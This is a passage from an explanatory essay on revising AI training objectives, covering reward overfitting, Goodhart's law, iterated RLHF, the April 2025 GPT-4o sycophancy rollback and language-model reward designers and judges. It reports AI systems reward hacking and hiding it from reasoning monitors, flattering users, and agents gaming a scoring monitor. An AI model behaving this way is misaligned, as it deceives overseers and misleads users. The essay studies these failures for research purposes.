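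A changing specification also makes progress harder to measure. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that its models followed the Spec much better than its best system had the previous May, but said that some of the difference might come from changes to the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented a test suite that measures how well models follow the Spec. In results from that suite, OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement over time to judging older models by newer rules. Invented scores show how large this effect could be.

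| | Scored on the old rules | Scored on the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 74% |
| New model | 82% | 88% |

The new model leads by 14 points on the new rules. If it led by only 2 on the old rules, most of the 14-point lead would arise because the old model could not have been trained on rules that did not yet exist. OpenAI keeps old versions of the rules available, so anyone could write tests for them and measure the missing scores.

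In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap.

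Each approach makes a different kind of drift easier to see. When a specification explains the purpose of an instruction, a reader can check whether later instructions still serve it. But rewording an explanation may change behavior in many situations without reversing any rule, and a line-by-line comparison of the text would not reveal that. For a specification that relies on explanations, it makes more sense to run the old and new models on the same fixed cases and compare what they do. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing these documents, so companies largely decide for themselves what to record.

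### When drift is an improvement

Criteria drift is not always a fault, and fixing criteria before anyone sees a result can preserve a bad standard. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues did something like this, twice marking an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Those grades would look stable in any analysis, but they would teach the software a standard the reviewer had abandoned. Fixed criteria would also lock in every omission from the first round, such as the missing count of reversals in the warning system.

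Specification drift is harder to defend because, by definition, nobody decided on it, but the result is not necessarily bad. Suppose years of small fixes to a collision warning system have also made it good at keeping traffic flowing, and airlines have come to rely on that. Restoring the original objective might do more harm than good. Whoever is responsible for the system should check how much the drift has increased the risk of collisions, then decide whether to adopt the new purpose.

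A team should also be more suspicious when reviewers loosen a standard than when they tighten it. Learning can move standards either way, but habituation tends to loosen them, because people who get used to a fault accept more of it. When reviewers add a criterion, the team can usually apply it to the reference cases and carry on, though it should check that the criterion is not superficial, such as the number of references in an answer. When reviewers relax a criterion, the team should ask for the reason and try it on people who have not been through the earlier rounds. Some relaxations will pass this test. For example, the ACAS X evaluators accepted a reversal when the other aircraft had maneuvered into danger after the first alert, and a newcomer can check that reason by watching the encounter.

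## Faults that repeated revision introduces

Even if reviewers apply the same standards throughout, an objective can be worse after ten rounds of revision than after five. Each round uses the same optimizer, the same test cases and mostly the same people, so the revisions gradually adapt the objective to them. An objective is overfitted if it gives good results only with the optimizer, test cases or reviewers that shaped it. Revision can also hide a fault if a new penalty applies only to the part that reviewers can see.

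### Tuning a reward to one learning program

A reward function has to express what the designer wants and also give the learning program enough guidance to find it. Designers who work by trial and error keep whichever reward function trains well, and that may depend on the program. Booth and colleagues measured this with a version of the hungry and thirsty agent from the first section. Their agent gets 200 steps per episode, and its score is again the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the reward functions that plainly favored staying at the water, which left 5,196.

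They trained ten agents on each reward function with Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, and repeated this with different settings, including the learning rate and the discount factor. The learning rate controls how strongly each new experience changes what the agent has learned. The discount factor sets how much value a reward keeps for each step of delay, so at 0.8 a reward one step away is worth 80% as much as an immediate one. In a smaller experiment, they used 107 reward functions to train agents with Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

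For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by the agents' scores and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs.

| Rankings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | about 54% |
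| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | about 52% |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | about 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | about 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | about 63% |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 | about 46% to 57% |

Knowing which of two reward functions worked better under one setting barely helps predict which will work better under another, since a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise, because ten training runs give only a rough average and noise pushes tau towards zero. But the largest differences are real. Booth and colleagues retrained an agent on one reward function 1,000 times under each of two discount factors. The agent avoided hunger on about 3% of steps with a factor of 0.99 and about 24% with 0.8.

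They also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward for this agent. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and tried 4.1 reward functions on average. The researchers then retrained agents on every one of these reward functions, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They called a final choice overfitted if another of that person's attempts did clearly better with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was right for at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them tried a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted another that scored 1,031.

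The 68% is probably too high an estimate of how often experts overfit. Each final choice could lose to several other attempts under three algorithms, and some of those losses would happen by chance. The participants also had little reason to avoid overfitting. The researchers had said they would judge each reward function with the participant's own algorithm and settings, and had offered $10 to the top ten.

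Most engineering teams are in the same position, since they have one optimizer and want it to work. When someone later upgrades the algorithm, performance drops for no obvious reason. Comparisons between algorithms are also biased toward the one the designers used while revising the reward function. A team can guard against this by training each serious candidate with a second algorithm, or at least with other settings, before accepting it. The plain evaluation metric is also a useful baseline, since it was the best reward function for both PPO and A2C in the experiment with 107 reward functions.

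ACAS X is less prone to this fault. Dynamic programming finds the lowest-cost policy for a given model, so any other correct solver should produce practically the same table.

### Scoring single steps when the program adds them up

Of the 30 experts, 16 (53%) made a more basic mistake. In at least one layout, the best possible policy under their reward function was not the behavior they wanted. Booth and colleagues attribute this mainly to how people choose reward values. Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was and used those judgments as rewards, but a learning algorithm maximizes the discounted sum of rewards over a whole run.

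One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and set the rewards for these states to 1 and −1. The participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under those rewards is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

A delivery robot shows the arithmetic. Suppose it has 50 steps to bring a parcel to a door that is four steps away, and the designer chooses these rewards:

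- −1 for each step away from the door
- +1 for each step spent waiting at the door
- +10 for handing over the parcel, which ends the run

Each number looks reasonable, since being at the door is better than being in the street and delivering is better still. A robot that delivers at once earns −4 + 10 = 6. A robot that waits at the door for 45 steps and delivers on the last one earns −4 + 45 + 10 = 51, so the optimizer will produce a robot that waits.

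The obvious revision is to raise the reward for delivery. Without discounting, this doesn't help, because the robot collects the larger reward at the end anyway. With a discount factor γ and a delivery reward R, waiting one more step is worthwhile when

1 + γR > R

or, put differently, when R is less than 1 / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.8 the limit is 5, so the original reward of 10 works and the designer may never notice a problem. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 100. A designer who sees the robot loiter and keeps raising the reward until it stops will end up just above 100, and the loitering will return for anyone who uses a factor of 0.999. Scoring single steps can thus lead to the kind of overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

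The designer should instead stop rewarding the robot for waiting. A small penalty for each step at the door would do this. Another option is to add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from situation s to s′, where Φ is any rating of how good situations are. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this bonus does not change which policy is best. If Φ is 1 at the door and 0 in the street, the robot receives γ when it arrives and loses 1 − γ for each step it waits. Designers can therefore keep their ratings of situations if they reward changes in the rating.

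Knowing about the problem doesn't always prevent it. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up. One of them warned that an agent might prefer collecting rewards at the water to searching for food, yet submitted a reward function that had this fault when food and water were in opposite corners, though it worked when they were in adjacent corners.

That pattern was common. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners. The software drew a new layout at random for each agent, and participants had to train at least three agents. Someone who trained only three had about a 30% chance of never seeing a layout with food and water in opposite corners.

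### Why the best of many versions disappoints

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now a general warning that a measure gets less reliable when it becomes a target. For example, settings of a warning system that do well on 200 test encounters are usually good. But if a team keeps revising until the score on those 200 encounters is high, it will also find settings that do well only on those encounters.

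Luck alone can produce a large apparent gain. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a system, each of which would handle 70% of all possible cases correctly. On a sample of 200 cases, each version's score will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 75% on average, the best of 20 about 76% and the best of 100 about 78%. On new cases, the winner will score about 70%. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same cases, because their scores then rise and fall together.

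When the versions really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If both the true scores and the errors follow normal distributions, the expected real share of the lead is

V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance caused by the sample. If the two are equal, a version that scored 8 points above the average is probably about 4 points better than average. Later rounds tend to make this worse, because the versions become more alike while the sampling error stays the same.

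Booth and colleagues, for example, singled out a reward function because it produced very different results with two algorithms. Over ten training runs each, the average score was 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. They then did 30 more training runs with each algorithm. The midpoint of the range they report for these runs is about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The difference is still large, but only a little more than half as large as when they selected the case.

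Repairs can also inflate the score. A version that scores 70% on 200 cases fails 60 of them. If engineers study those failures and fix five, the score rises to 72.5%, whether or not the change helps with any case outside the sample. The ACAS X team found faults and measured its final results on the same encounters, so those results could be inflated in this way.

The usual remedy for overfitting is to set some cases aside at the start and score only the final candidate on them. A team that checks these cases after every round and keeps the version that does best is tuning to them too, so it needs new ones. If five pilots review every round, some of the changes will reflect their personal tastes, so a few pilots who have taken no part should judge the last version. The clearest symptom of overfitting is a large gap between scores on the familiar and new cases, or between the judgments of the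 regular and new reviewers. New reviewers may also disagree because the regular ones have changed their standards, so the team should find out the cause before it revises anything.

### Retraining a reward model in rounds

Developers of language models have automated much of this loop with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which response people would prefer. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula from the section on comparisons. The language model then generates responses to many prompts, far more than people could grade themselves, and training raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly.

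The reward model is the objective here, and it is only an approximation of what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the typical result of optimizing a fixed reward model. Its score almost always keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it improves for a while and then often falls. This is called overoptimization, and it is Goodhart's law at work. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

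r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The reward model gives response y to prompt x the score r(x, y). The language model now gives that response with probability π, and the starting model gave it with probability π₀. A larger β keeps the two probabilities closer together. The average of log(π/π₀), known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved.

The penalty slows the problem but doesn't remove its cause. The reward model learned from the starting model's responses, but training leads the language model to write kinds of responses the reward model has never seen. Developers therefore often work in rounds, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's responses and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this helps.

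The experiments used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of people, as the standard for true quality. It supplied the comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each round and scored the results. The reward models trained on its comparisons had 70 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million. The experiments ran for four rounds, and most were repeated eight times with different random seeds.

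Repeated rounds did reduce overoptimization. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the language model had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between the small reward model's scores and the true ones had narrowed. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

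How they carried information from one round to the next made a large difference:

| Choice | What worked best | What happened with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | All comparisons from all rounds | The latest round alone, or a sample from all rounds, still beat a single round but by less |
| Reward models used | The latest one, trained on all comparisons | Averaging old and new reward models brought little with small models and more with larger ones |
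| Starting point for the language model | The original model, every time | Continuing from the last model failed to recover from early overoptimization |

Pooling the comparisons also gives the reward model more data, up to four times as much by the last round, which may partly explain its advantage. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because a reward model trained only on the latest round also prevented the collapse, with no more comparisons than the first-round model had. Having comparisons of the kind of responses the language model was now writing must have helped.

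The model each round starts from matters because a language model retains behavior it learned in earlier rounds. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though the objective had improved by then. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous model and that model's own starting point led to steady improvement, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong still did not recover.

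Teams in other fields can also keep every old complaint and test case when they revise an objective, and optimize from scratch instead of adjusting the last result. The ACAS X engineers optimized from scratch in every round, which took minutes. Doing so for a large language model is far more expensive.

The simulated reviewer's judgment was correct by definition, but real people sometimes prefer a response that is worse for them. Retraining the reward model on more of their comparisons would make it better at predicting these mistaken preferences, and the next round would produce more of the worse responses. None of the remedies Wolf and colleagues tested addresses this problem.

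### Penalizing what reviewers can see

Reviewers often notice a fault through some outward sign, and a team may then add a penalty for that sign to the objective. The optimizer can lower the penalty by removing either the fault or only the sign. Suppose the team with the invented warning system counts a reversal only when "climb" changes directly to "descend". A policy that cancels the first alert, stays silent for one second and then issues the opposite alert still gives pilots contradictory advice, but it has no reversals by that count.

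This problem has become pressing with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read that reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. Models often mention these shortcuts in their reasoning, but training that rewards or penalizes the reasoning itself can teach a model to stop mentioning them.

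Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from an existing training run. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

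If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and their number grew by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would then be 126.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Someone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have found 61% fewer matches and concluded that the model was cheating less.

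Google also examined a comparable run in which training no longer put direct pressure on the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the model's silence about hacking, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, which might have happened anyway. We also can't tell from two small runs how strong the effect would be in a larger model.

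The effect is in the direction one would expect from the incentives. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes the tests, and passing earns 1 point. If mentioning a shortcut carries a penalty of 0.7, honest work earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.3, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. The penalty makes honest work score higher than a mentioned shortcut, but an unmentioned shortcut still scores highest, however large the penalty is.

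Developers can avoid this problem by leaving the written reasoning out of the objective. The model's reasoning may then openly discuss cheating, but developers can use it to find the cheating. They can then fix the tests that the shortcuts exploit, or penalize shortcuts they detect in the finished code. More generally, a team should measure each important fault in at least two ways and keep one of those measures out of the objective. If the fault disappears from the measure in the objective but the other measure shows no improvement, the revision has only hidden the fault.

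### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Many users had liked the update in testing, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

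OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

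Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while an agreeable answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the agreeable answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Two new signals with this same bias, each weighted at 20%, would therefore pass if tested separately, but adding both would favor the agreeable answer.

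Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. Some of the staff who spend time talking to each new model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

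The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who gets an encouraging reply to a bad plan may press thumbs-up at once and regret the plan a month later. OpenAI also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

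Another reason the A/B test was a weak check is that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just turned into a training signal. A model trained to earn more approval will tend to get more approval in the test, whether or not its answers have improved, so collecting more of the same feedback would not have helped. The testers' impressions were the only evidence in the review that training had not targeted.

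These accounts come from OpenAI, which made the mistake, and they contain no measurements of how sycophantic the model was or how much each change contributed. The role of the thumbs signal is plausible, but OpenAI does not report testing it by training the model without that signal.

OpenAI promised several changes to its review process:

- Problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative.
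- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The commitment to act on qualitative evidence is the most important of these and the hardest to apply. Almost any update will make some tester uneasy, and OpenAI does not say how often such unease had proved unfounded. A team that stopped for every vague objection would release very little. But a team can ask uneasy testers to save the conversations that bothered them, and it can then look for what these have in common and write a test for it before deciding whether to release the update. The ACAS X evaluators did much the same when they described a bad encounter in general terms and had software search for others like it. OpenAI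 already had researchers studying how models mirror users and encourage emotional reliance, so it could have built on their work.

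## Giving the review or the revision to language models

In most of the cases so far, people both revised the objective and judged the results. Language models can now do either job, and some systems leave both to them. In the notation of the first section, a model that writes reward functions proposes R, and a model that rates the trained policy stands in for F, the designer's judgment. Having a model judge the results is riskier than having one write the reward. Low scores usually reveal a badly written reward, but a bad judge can approve the wrong policy, and nothing later in the loop will correct the mistake unless a person checks.

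### One round of Eureka

Eureka, built by Ma and colleagues in 2023, gives a language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, but no existing reward function. The model then writes several reward functions as short programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from a run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions. Software checked that each one ran properly, then trained a policy on each for a million time steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% with the worst reward function to 89% with the best.

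Eureka kept the best reward and discarded the other seven. It sent the model a record of how each term had changed during training, including the terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centered, and the model wrote a revised reward. The record helps the model work out why the arm failed, which it can't tell from the success rate alone. Suppose the term for reaching the button climbs to its maximum early on while the term for pressing it stays near zero. The arm has learned to hover over the button, much as the delivery robot in the previous section learned to wait at the door. An arm that never moved would also have a success rate of 0%, but it would need a different correction.

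All eight rewards came from the same model and the same instructions, so a team that asked for only one could easily have got a useless one. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) varied the number of candidates per round on two robot tasks, using a related system called RDA. The final policies succeeded 20% of the time with one candidate, 51% with two, and 100% with eight, though using eight required eight times as much training as using one.

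Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The test was fairly strict because engineers had tuned the learning program's settings to suit the experts' rewards.

### Ranking by score, by people or by a vision model

Eureka can choose the best reward function only if someone has already written a score for the finished behavior. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone who could write a good score for a task like driving could probably write a good reward too, and it uses human judgments instead. In each round, ten people compared 20 pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and ticked boxes for what they liked and disliked. An Elo rating system, like the one used in chess, turned their choices into a score for each reward function. A language model then changed one term of a successful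 reward function or combined terms from two.

Hazra and colleagues tested what the human choices added by running the same search with a hand-written score instead. New reviewers then compared the final policies on three tasks and rated those from the human-guided search higher on all three. The leads were 46 to 72 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 57% to 60% of comparisons. That is a modest gain for 200 comparisons per round, and the results come from only two runs per task.

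RDA replaces the human reviewers with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The model split this instruction into seven subtasks, then watched recordings of each policy and rated every subtask from 0 to 1, giving reasons. One early policy moved the package by leaning its torso against it. The model gave it 0.5 for placing both hands on the package, then made the reward for pushing proportional to the contact of whichever hand had less, which no change of weights could have done. If contact is 0.9 for one hand and 0.1 for the other, the robot now gets a tenth of the reward for pushing, whereas using the average would give it half.

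Over the rounds, the policy's rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while Eureka's policy got 0.28. But another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, gave these ratings, so they don't show that people would agree. The judge inside RDA also had information besides the video, since its explanation for the 0.5 includes the simulator's readings for hand contact.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split the review between a model and a person. Their system trained five agents per round to drive in a racing game. A vision-language model compared every pair and picked a winner, and one of the researchers commented only on the winner. To check the model's choices, ten people who knew the game compared some of the same pairs.

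| Who judged the pair | Agreement with the human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Another person, from video | 79% |
| The model, from video and driving data | 74% |
| The model, from driving data alone | 71% |
| The model, from video alone | 63% |

Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, so the model was nearly as good as a person when it had the driving data and much worse when it had only the video.

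The person's comments mattered more than the ranking results might suggest. With them, all ten runs of the system produced an agent that met the limits on collisions and leaving the track. When a language model wrote the comments, only three of ten runs did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Each run had only four rounds, so a few comments from a researcher who knew the sport were enough. An ordinary player might not have done as well.

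### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Each of these systems did well in its developers' own tests, but the tests differed in tasks, language models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, puts the methods into one program, BIRD, so that they differ only in the choices their developers made. It compares six of them (Eureka, REvolve, RDA, RF-Agent, R* and CARD) on 21 simulated robot tasks. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. CARD trained four policies per run, and the other five methods each trained 40, in five rounds of eight.

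REvolve did best overall, and only RDA beat it, on the humanoid tasks. Among the others, no method consistently beat another by a clear margin. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organizes its attempts as a branching tree, had reported better results than the leading earlier methods, but BIRD did not reproduce that lead, perhaps partly because it cut RF-Agent's search from 11 rounds to five. REvolve's success may support its practice of keeping several promising rewards instead of only the best one. It is not evidence for asking people, because BIRD ran REvolve with benchmark scores in place of human choices.

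The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Four clearly helped:

- judging the version of a policy that did best on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by whether they completed the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

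The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects, including several that sound sensible, such as adding tips on writing rewards or showing the model the simulator's source code, as Eureka does. Some may still help on particular tasks. With 30 tests, chance alone would make about one choice look helpful, so one of the four that looked helpful may not really help.

As the first section mentioned, later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because they mainly adjusted coefficients. As evidence, the researchers note that the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward hardly changed over five rounds. This is weak support, because a reward could change a great deal while staying equally far from the benchmark's. A more informative test of revision gave Eureka 16 candidates for each of ten robot-arm tasks. On seven tasks, it did about equally well however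 the candidates were divided into rounds. On the other three, writing all 16 at once with no feedback did worst. Feedback therefore helped mainly on tasks that the first attempts hadn't solved.

A stronger model may rely less on adjusting coefficients. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents trying to shorten the training of an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by cutting the schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while the newer Claude Fable came up with new ideas.

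The BIRD researchers also built two recipes of their own. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 variations on four robot-arm tasks and stopped at one that raised the success rate by 21 percentage points. This recipe, ERA-U, makes five changes:

- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- The judge rates the best version of each policy instead of the last.
- The judge gives a continuous score.
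- The judge sees the simulator's state as well as the video.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better.

The second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward. ERA-S came first over all 21 tasks and ERA-U second. The order stayed the same when the researchers left out every task they had used during development, so overfitting to those tasks doesn't explain the ranking. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is less certain.

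### What a judge can't see in a video

A higher score is useful only if it reflects what the designer wants. To check this, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully the policy in each clip completed its task. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the study's purpose, and two authors can't represent users or patients. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and scores ranked the clips in the same order.

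| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm handling objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robot caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The last two correlations are low for opposite reasons. On Assistax, the raters' judgments were more favorable than the scores. The raters saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching its target, which the score measures. Better cameras might help with this. On HumanoidBench, the raters' judgments were less favorable than the scores, which reward posture and forward speed. The raters saw robots that weren't really walking or crawling, including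 the nine high-scoring policies from the first section that looked unnatural. Fixing this requires a different score. The exact figures are uncertain, since the Assistax correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 0.76 and HumanoidBench has only two tasks.

Force is hard to judge from video because a simulated tool resting on an arm can look the same whether it presses gently or hard enough to injure. The judge in BIRD also sees only 20 frames of each recording. In a 1,000-step run, that is one frame every 50 steps, so a five-step spike in force has about a 10% chance of being captured in a frame. The policy from the first section that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons did badly on a second Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences, so the problem was detectable from the simulator's numbers, though it could easily be missed on video.

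Speed is hard to estimate for a related reason. A viewer needs to know how far the robot moved between two frames and how much time passed. Without a visible scale, or with a camera that follows the robot, neither a person nor a model can tell 0.7 meters per second from 1. A strange gait makes it harder, because limbs can move quickly without carrying the body forward quickly.

On policies with low and medium scores, the vision-language model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings were. On high-scoring policies, the model's average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. Some of the model's measured error may come from correct ratings, since the benchmark gave high scores to some policies that deserved low ones. But if the model does get worse at judging policies as they improve, it will be least reliable in the last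 rounds, when the team is choosing among the finalists.

Real robots are no easier to judge. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 vision-language models rate 2,831 recordings on a five-point scale of progress, and none did well on every kind of task. Special training helped more than size: a fairly small model that they trained on 45,000 rated recordings came first. In separate simulations, more accurate judges led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. A team can therefore learn a lot about a judge by testing it on recordings that people have already rated, before using it to train robots.

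### When the wording changes the verdict

Automated judges' scores also depend on how the task is worded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues showed models the same recording with the instruction phrased in different ways (*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, 2026). In one case, a model gave a robot 1 out of 5 when the instruction was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 when it was "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

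Jeung and colleagues tested 2,390 recordings with about nine phrasings each and counted how often a model rated the same recording as a failure under one phrasing and a success under another. When the rewording turned an action into a goal or vice versa, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave conflicting ratings for 16% of recordings, GPT-5.1 for 30% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 61%. Any single rewording reversed the original verdict much less often, about 5%, 10% and 26% of the time respectively. The two models from *RoboReward* gave conflicting ratings for only 9% and 11% of recordings. Newer general models may do better, but within the families tested, larger models weren't reliably more consistent.

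Rephrasing an instruction several ways and flagging the recordings with conflicting ratings would catch many of these errors, but it can't catch a wrong description. The BIRD researchers found that some of their task descriptions were inaccurate, and that the camera in some clips hid the outcome the model was supposed to rate. The model rated those clips anyway. People noticed the problem when they watched the clips, and the researchers rendered them again from better angles.

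### Agents that revise training methods

Agents can also revise the training method while the measure of success stays fixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score.

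Chen and colleagues designed that score to resist shortcuts. For each of three to five benchmarks, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes, then takes the geometric mean. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. The agents never saw the test questions, and any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had no information about. In a separate test, agents that optimized for only one benchmark found methods that did not carry over.

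The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison was uneven, because the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The result is still good evidence that agents can revise a method productively when people have chosen sound measures.

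A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other cases involved copying a benchmark's format or disguising a forbidden step. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

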